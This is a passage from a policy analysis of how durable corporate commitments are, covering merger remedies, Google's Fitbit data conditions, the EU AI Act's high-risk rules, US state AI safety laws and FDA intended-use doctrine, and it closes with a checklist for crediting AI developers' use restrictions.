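Competition authorities often prefer to make merging firms sell part of their business, because a completed sale needs little further supervision, while a promise about conduct must be monitored for years. In a 2017 review of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012, the FTC judged that more than 80% of the 50 orders it studied most closely had preserved or restored competition. Every sale of a complete, ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets. The few orders about mergers between suppliers and their customers, which mostly restrict conduct, also succeeded.

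The economist John Kwoka's review of studies of past US mergers was less favorable to conduct promises. He found that prices rose more after mergers that authorities had approved with conduct conditions than after those with forced sales. Economists at the FTC replied that he had too few cases to support this. Both studies measured competition and prices, so they are only indirect evidence of how often firms keep their promises.

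In 2010 the US Justice Department let Live Nation, a concert promoter, merge with Ticketmaster on the condition that it would not punish venues for using rival ticket sellers. In 2019 the department found that Live Nation had repeatedly done this, so it extended the conditions by five and a half years and added a monitor. A firm can therefore break a binding commitment for years if nobody checks on it, but the department could act once it found the violations.

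For personal data, the nearest equivalent to a forced sale is deletion, as when a Disney subsidiary paid to have Toysmart's customer list destroyed. Because a firm cannot misuse deleted data, it matters more that the FTC did not require deletion in the OkCupid case.

### Contracts and the power to amend them

Most online terms include a clause that lets the firm change them. A writer on LexBlog criticized privacy policies that leave users to check for updates, because the firm can loosen its practices the next day without their knowing. US courts set some limits on such changes. In 2007 a federal appeals court refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that his provider, Talk America, had merely posted on its website. But if a firm gives clear notice, courts often treat continued use of the service as agreement to the new terms.

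EU law is stricter than US law. There, a term in a consumer contract may be unfair if it lets the firm change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract. In the US, someone who sues over a broken privacy policy may first have to show that the policy was part of a contract, and then that the breach caused them a loss, which is difficult when the service was free.

Complaints sometimes work faster than lawsuits. Zoom changed its terms in a way that seemed to allow AI training on customers' content, then said after an outcry that it would not do this without consent. Andrews reports that Adobe made a similar clarification. Both companies sell to businesses, which may explain why they responded quickly.

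A firm cannot change a negotiated business contract alone, and the customer's lawyers can define the limit precisely, add a right to inspect, and set what the firm owes for breaking it. The customer can also withhold a large payment. DeepMind's hospital contracts, for example, continued to limit what Google could do with patients' records after the Streams team moved there.

However, a contract protects only the people who negotiate it. The two sides can agree to drop a limit without telling anyone, and a powerful customer can negotiate limits away, as the Pentagon did with AI developers.

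### Do binding commitments last longer?

The Fitbit commitment has outlasted the promises about data at WhatsApp and DeepMind. But it has not yet lasted as long as two unilateral promises that later failed, one about the Oculus login (6.4 years) and one about DoubleClick's records (about eight years).

Firms also have some choice over which commitments they accept, and they more readily accept those that limit little they want to do. Google promised not to use Fitbit data for ads before any regulator asked, and wrote in *An update on Fitbit* that the deal was "about devices, not data". Fitbit had a limited share of the European smartwatch market, and Google knew a great deal about its users without Fitbit's data. If Google never much wanted the data for ads, the trustee has had little to prevent.

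Google probably gave up something of value by making the commitment, though. The Commission thought the data was valuable enough that Google's use of it could harm rivals, and it accepted Google's offer only after the offer had been significantly improved in response to other companies' feedback. Google may have wanted the option of using the data later, which the conditions took away.

A binding commitment seems to make a breach more expensive without reliably preventing it. Facebook and Twitter were already under FTC orders when they used phone numbers collected for security to target ads. Both paid heavily to settle, whereas Facebook paid the FTC nothing when it broke its promise about WhatsApp data in 2016.

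The best evidence that binding rules work comes from rules that firms did not choose, such as the privacy laws that seem to have made OpenAI, Meta and Ring more careful in some places than in others. Fitbit will face a harder test around the end of 2030, when its conditions expire unless the Commission extends them. If they expire, Google can decide for itself whether to use the data for ads.

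## How do regulators treat AI developers' use restrictions, and how should they?

The European Commission accepted Google's Fitbit promise only after adding a monitor and penalties. Most AI developers' use restrictions have neither, but some laws already attach consequences to what a developer writes about how people may use its system.

### The purpose a developer states

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it helps keep a regulated product, such as a medical device, safe, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging people's credit. The provider, meaning the firm that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks, document how it works, let people oversee it and show that it meets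 the Act's requirements.

The amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A firm that sells a general chatbot and forbids customers to rank job applicants with it might therefore hope to avoid the duties the Act attaches to that use.

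The European Commission tried to prevent this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It expects the presumption to be hard to rebut, because many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions in government.

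This approach could penalize a developer that allows a sensitive use on conditions more than one that bans the use but never enforces the ban. Anthropic's 2026 usage policy, for example, lets employers rank candidates with Claude if a qualified person reviews the results and the candidates know AI is being used. Those conditions protect applicants, but they do not exclude the use, so a regulator could cite them as evidence that Anthropic intended it.

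The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Businesses had until July 23 to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Developers can argue that the Commission has blurred the Act's distinction between uses a provider intends and uses it only foresees. The Commission can answer that the definition of intended purpose already covers sales materials, so a provider cannot advertise a use and then exclude it in the small print.

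### When a customer changes the purpose

If a developer consistently rules out hiring uses and a recruitment agency turns the developer's chatbot into a tool that ranks applicants anyway, Article 25 of the Act makes the agency the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The agency takes on the provider's duties, and the developer no longer counts as the provider of that particular system.

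Normally the developer must then help the agency comply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. Regulators can fine a developer that refuses. But a developer owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

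Without the exception, developers would have to help customers do what they had told them not to do. But the exception gives every developer a reason to write such a ban, whether or not it plans to enforce it. A developer qualifies by stating the limit clearly, even if it has never closed an account for breaking it. If the agency uses the chatbot despite the ban, it will know less about the chatbot's weaknesses, and job applicants will bear the consequences.

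Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of AI models and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. That paragraph has no matching exception for a supplier that has ruled out high-risk uses, and it is unclear how the two rules interact. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards had appeared.

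Changing a high-risk system's intended purpose after it has passed its assessment counts as a "substantial modification", and the provider must have it assessed again. The Act therefore discourages providers from loosening a stated purpose but does not forbid it. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Rewriting a usage policy is arguably not a design change, so a developer might be able to drop a restriction on an older system without triggering the rules. However, AI developers update their systems so often that few could rely on this exemption for long.

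### Usage policies as official documents

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not postpone them (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026). Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to firms that build on its model. Prighter's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII* list what each must contain, and both include "the acceptable use policies applicable".

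Neither list specifies which uses a policy must forbid or how the developer must enforce it. A developer has to keep both sets of documents up to date, but it could drop a ban and still comply if it updated them the same day. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, but not from the extra duties for models that pose a "systemic risk".

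The 2026 amendments also created a way to make a company's promises binding. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. If a company under investigation offers commitments that would bring it into line with the Act, the office can make them binding and must publish its decision. It can fine a company that breaks them and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

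This resembles the Fitbit arrangement, but it is more public and has no trustee. It also applies more narrowly, because the office must already have opened an investigation and the commitments must concern the AI Act. A promise about advertising would usually not qualify.

EU legislators gave use restrictions some explicit weight in a ban that has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification.

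The explanatory text lists "usage restrictions" as one possible safeguard, alongside cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A ban written into a usage policy would be unlikely to meet that test by itself.

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer's own restrictions matter more for these systems, but a customer can remove them by insisting on "any lawful use" terms, as the Pentagon did.

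### California, New York and Illinois

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires developers to include a specific term in their licenses. The act covers AI systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. The legislature later set its start date as August 2, 2026. Developers must build in hidden markers that identify the output as AI-generated. A developer that licenses its system to another firm must require that firm by contract to keep the markers working. If the developer learns that the firm has disabled them, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the firm must stop using the system. Developers that break the act owe $5,000 a day for each violation.

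The developer cannot quietly loosen this restriction, because the state wrote it. But the restriction is harder to enforce for models that people download, partly because many open-source licenses cannot be revoked.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, developers must also publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that:

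- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- does not follow its framework;
- does not publish a document that the law requires.

SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore punishes developers for making false statements or breaking their commitments, but not for changing those commitments openly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training. It published the new policy and explained it, so the change does not seem to have broken the law. Leaving the old promise on its website and ignoring it would have been legally riskier.

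New York modeled its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely on California's law. Like that law, it targets developers' false statements, not changes they make openly. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

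Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could make a ban on false statements much easier to enforce, because a regulator can rarely tell from outside whether a developer follows its framework. Their value will depend on what auditors check. In the chemical industry, certifying members' practices did not clearly reduce pollution or accidents.

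None of the three framework laws was written for promises about advertising, face recognition or military customers, so punishing a false statement about these subjects would require general consumer protection law.

### What a medicine's label leaves open

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has long dealt with sellers who describe their products' uses in ways that suit them. It treats a substance as a drug largely because of its intended use, so a seller can gain by denying that anyone is meant to take it. Under its rules, the agency therefore looks for the seller's "objective intent", which it can infer from the seller's statements, the product's design or how the seller distributes it.

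In December 2024, the FDA warned several online sellers of ingredients used in weight-loss injections. The sellers had labeled their products for research only, but the FDA concluded from their websites that the products were meant for people to inject. A federal court took a similar view in a 2001 case against people accused of selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, finding that it could tell what the balloons were for without a label.

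The FDA also limits this reasoning. Doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and drug companies often know when they do. Since 2021, FDA rules have made clear that this knowledge alone does not prove that a company intends the use. Otherwise, companies would risk breaking the law because of decisions that doctors are entitled to make.

Regulators could look for the same kinds of evidence about an AI developer by checking whether its sales staff demonstrate a use that its policy bans, whether it has built features for that use, and which customers it pursues. The Commission's draft guidelines already suggest a similar approach, but they focus more on what the provider writes than on how it behaves.

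Regulators should probably give more weight to what an AI developer knows about how its product is used than to what a drug company knows. A developer that hosts its own model can often detect a banned use and stop it, whereas a drug company cannot watch each patient take a pill or stop the treatment. If the developer keeps collecting payment instead of stopping the use, its ban is poor evidence of what it intends. A developer that releases a model for download is in a position closer to the drug company's.

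### Three ways to treat a restriction

Regulators could accept a stated restriction as reducing risk. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that developers should write bans on harmful uses into the licenses for their code and models. EU legislators accepted part of this reasoning in the Article 25 exception. The best argument for this approach is that the person who chooses a harmful use should answer for it, and that the maker of a general tool cannot assess every use in advance. Restrictions can also cover new harms before legislators act. The main weakness of restrictions is that developers can drop or ignore them, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of them.

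Regulators could instead ignore use restrictions and regulate what a system can do. In 2024 California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required safeguards for the largest models regardless of which uses their developers had banned. The US government also acted on what it thought a model could do when it cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This approach has advantages because a model's abilities stay the same when its developer rewrites a policy, regulators can test those abilities before release, and people planning an attack do not obey license terms.

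Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it did not consider whether a model was used in high-risk settings. His objection is strong for harms that don't require an unusually capable model. An employer can use an ordinary language model to discriminate, and a test for dangerous abilities would not flag that model. Many dangerous abilities also have good uses. For example, people can use a model that finds software flaws to fix them.

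The third option is to give a restriction partial credit, depending on how well the developer has secured it. The EU's ban on intimate images works this way, and the FDA's approach to labels is similar. Unlike the other two options, partial credit rewards developers for enforcing their rules. But it needs skilled regulators, gives them a lot of discretion and favors large firms that can afford audits. The table compares the three options for different kinds of model.

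| Approach | Model that people download | Model that the developer hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | Too generous, because the license mainly restrains firms that read it | Reasonable while the developer enforces it, but the developer can drop it later |
| Regulate abilities only | Suits severe dangers, because users can remove safeguards | Gives no credit for filters and account checks, so developers have less reason to build them |
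| Give partial credit | Little credit, unless the protection is hard to remove from the model | Credit depends on enforcement and on how hard it is for the developer to withdraw the restriction |

A simple formula shows why the two kinds of model need different treatment:

credit = c × h

Here c is the share of misuse that the restriction prevents while it is in force, and h is the chance that it stays in force for the period the regulator cares about. The formula assumes that the restriction prevents nothing once the developer drops it.

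In an invented example, the filters on a hosted model stop 80% of one kind of misuse, and the developer has a 70% chance of keeping them for five years. The credit is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The license of a downloadable model deters only 10% of the misuse but is 90% likely to last, so its credit is 9%. Neither restriction would be enough for a regulator who wanted to cut the misuse by two-thirds. A binding commitment that raised the filters' chance of lasting to 95% would raise their credit to 76%. The same commitment would barely raise the downloadable model's credit, because people can ignore its license.

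For the most severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, even 76% may be far too low. In those cases, a regulator has good reason to test a model's abilities first and count a use restriction only as an extra safeguard. Partial credit for restrictions suits serious but limited harms, such as unfair hiring tools or misuse of personal data, where a few failures would not be catastrophic.

### A checklist for partial credit

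Nobody can measure c and h precisely, but a regulator can look for the features that raise them:

1. Precise wording: could an outsider name an event that would clearly break the promise?
2. Notice before change: must the firm announce a change before it takes effect, and can it make the change alone?
3. Outside enforcement: can someone outside the firm order it to comply or make it pay?
4. Technical backing: does the design of the system make the excluded use difficult?
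5. Monitoring: does anyone check, and can that person see enough to notice a breach?
6. Cost of defection: would the firm lose more than it gained by breaking or dropping the promise?

Precise wording, technical backing and monitoring mostly affect how much misuse a restriction prevents. The other three mostly affect how long it lasts.

The next table applies the checklist to OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers and Google's commitments on Europeans' Fitbit data. Each feature scores 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if strong. A range means reasonable assessors could differ on the score.

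| Feature | OpenAI: no sale of user data | Score | Google: no Fitbit data for ads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise wording | "Never" is clear, but "sell" is open to interpretation | 1–2 | The decision defines the data, but the ban does not cover promotions for Google's own products | 1–2 |
| Notice before change | The advertising principles include no procedure for changes | 0 | Google needs the Commission's agreement | 2 |
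| Outside enforcement | Consumer and privacy law, with uncertain penalties | 1 | Fines and loss of the merger approval | 2 |
| Technical backing | OpenAI holds the data and could sell it | 0 | Separate storage and logged access, on Google's own systems | 1 |
| Monitoring | No known outside check | 0 | A trustee audits every six months but does not report to the public | 1–2 |
| Cost of defection | Embarrassment, some lost users and a weaker ad business | 1–2 | Large legal and commercial losses | 2 |
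| Total out of 12 | | 3–5 | | 9–11 |

Settling the disputed scores either way would not close the gap between the two promises, but most other comparisons would be closer and depend more on judgment. The assessment of OpenAI's wording depends largely on what counts as a sale. Under California's privacy law, exchanging data for something other than money can count as a sale. An assessor who used that definition would look more closely at the hashed email addresses and phone numbers that OpenAI sends to advertising platforms to promote its own products.

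It is harder to score what OpenAI would lose by breaking its promise not to sell user data, because it has little reason to sell the data. Its ad business depends on knowing things about users that advertisers do not, so selling the data would help its rivals. The promise will therefore probably last, even though almost nothing secures it. Some regulators would give credit for this because users are protected either way, while others would refuse because the protection could disappear when the business changes. A sensible compromise is to count the promise for a limited time and review it whenever the firm changes how it makes money.

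The score also depends on who is relying on the promise, and when. Google's promise would score about as low as OpenAI's for a Fitbit owner in the US, because the Commission's conditions do not cover US users. The score for Europeans will fall if the conditions expire.

A promise can score high and still allow the use people worry about. If OpenAI accepted an outside auditor and heavy penalties for selling data, it could still match advertisers' customer lists with ChatGPT users. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a promise addresses the harm before scoring how well the firm has secured it. Adding up the scores can also mislead, because a promise with excellent wording but no monitoring may do nothing. A regulator could require at least 1 point each for monitoring and outside enforcement before giving any credit. OpenAI's promise would fail that test, and Google's would pass.

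The regulator should also decide in advance what happens if the restriction changes. It could give a developer lighter duties if the developer agrees to report any loosening 30 days ahead, and restore the full duties on the day the change takes effect. A developer that had avoided the EU's high-risk rules by excluding hiring uses would then know which duties it would take on by dropping that exclusion, and could still drop it if the new business was worth the added duties.
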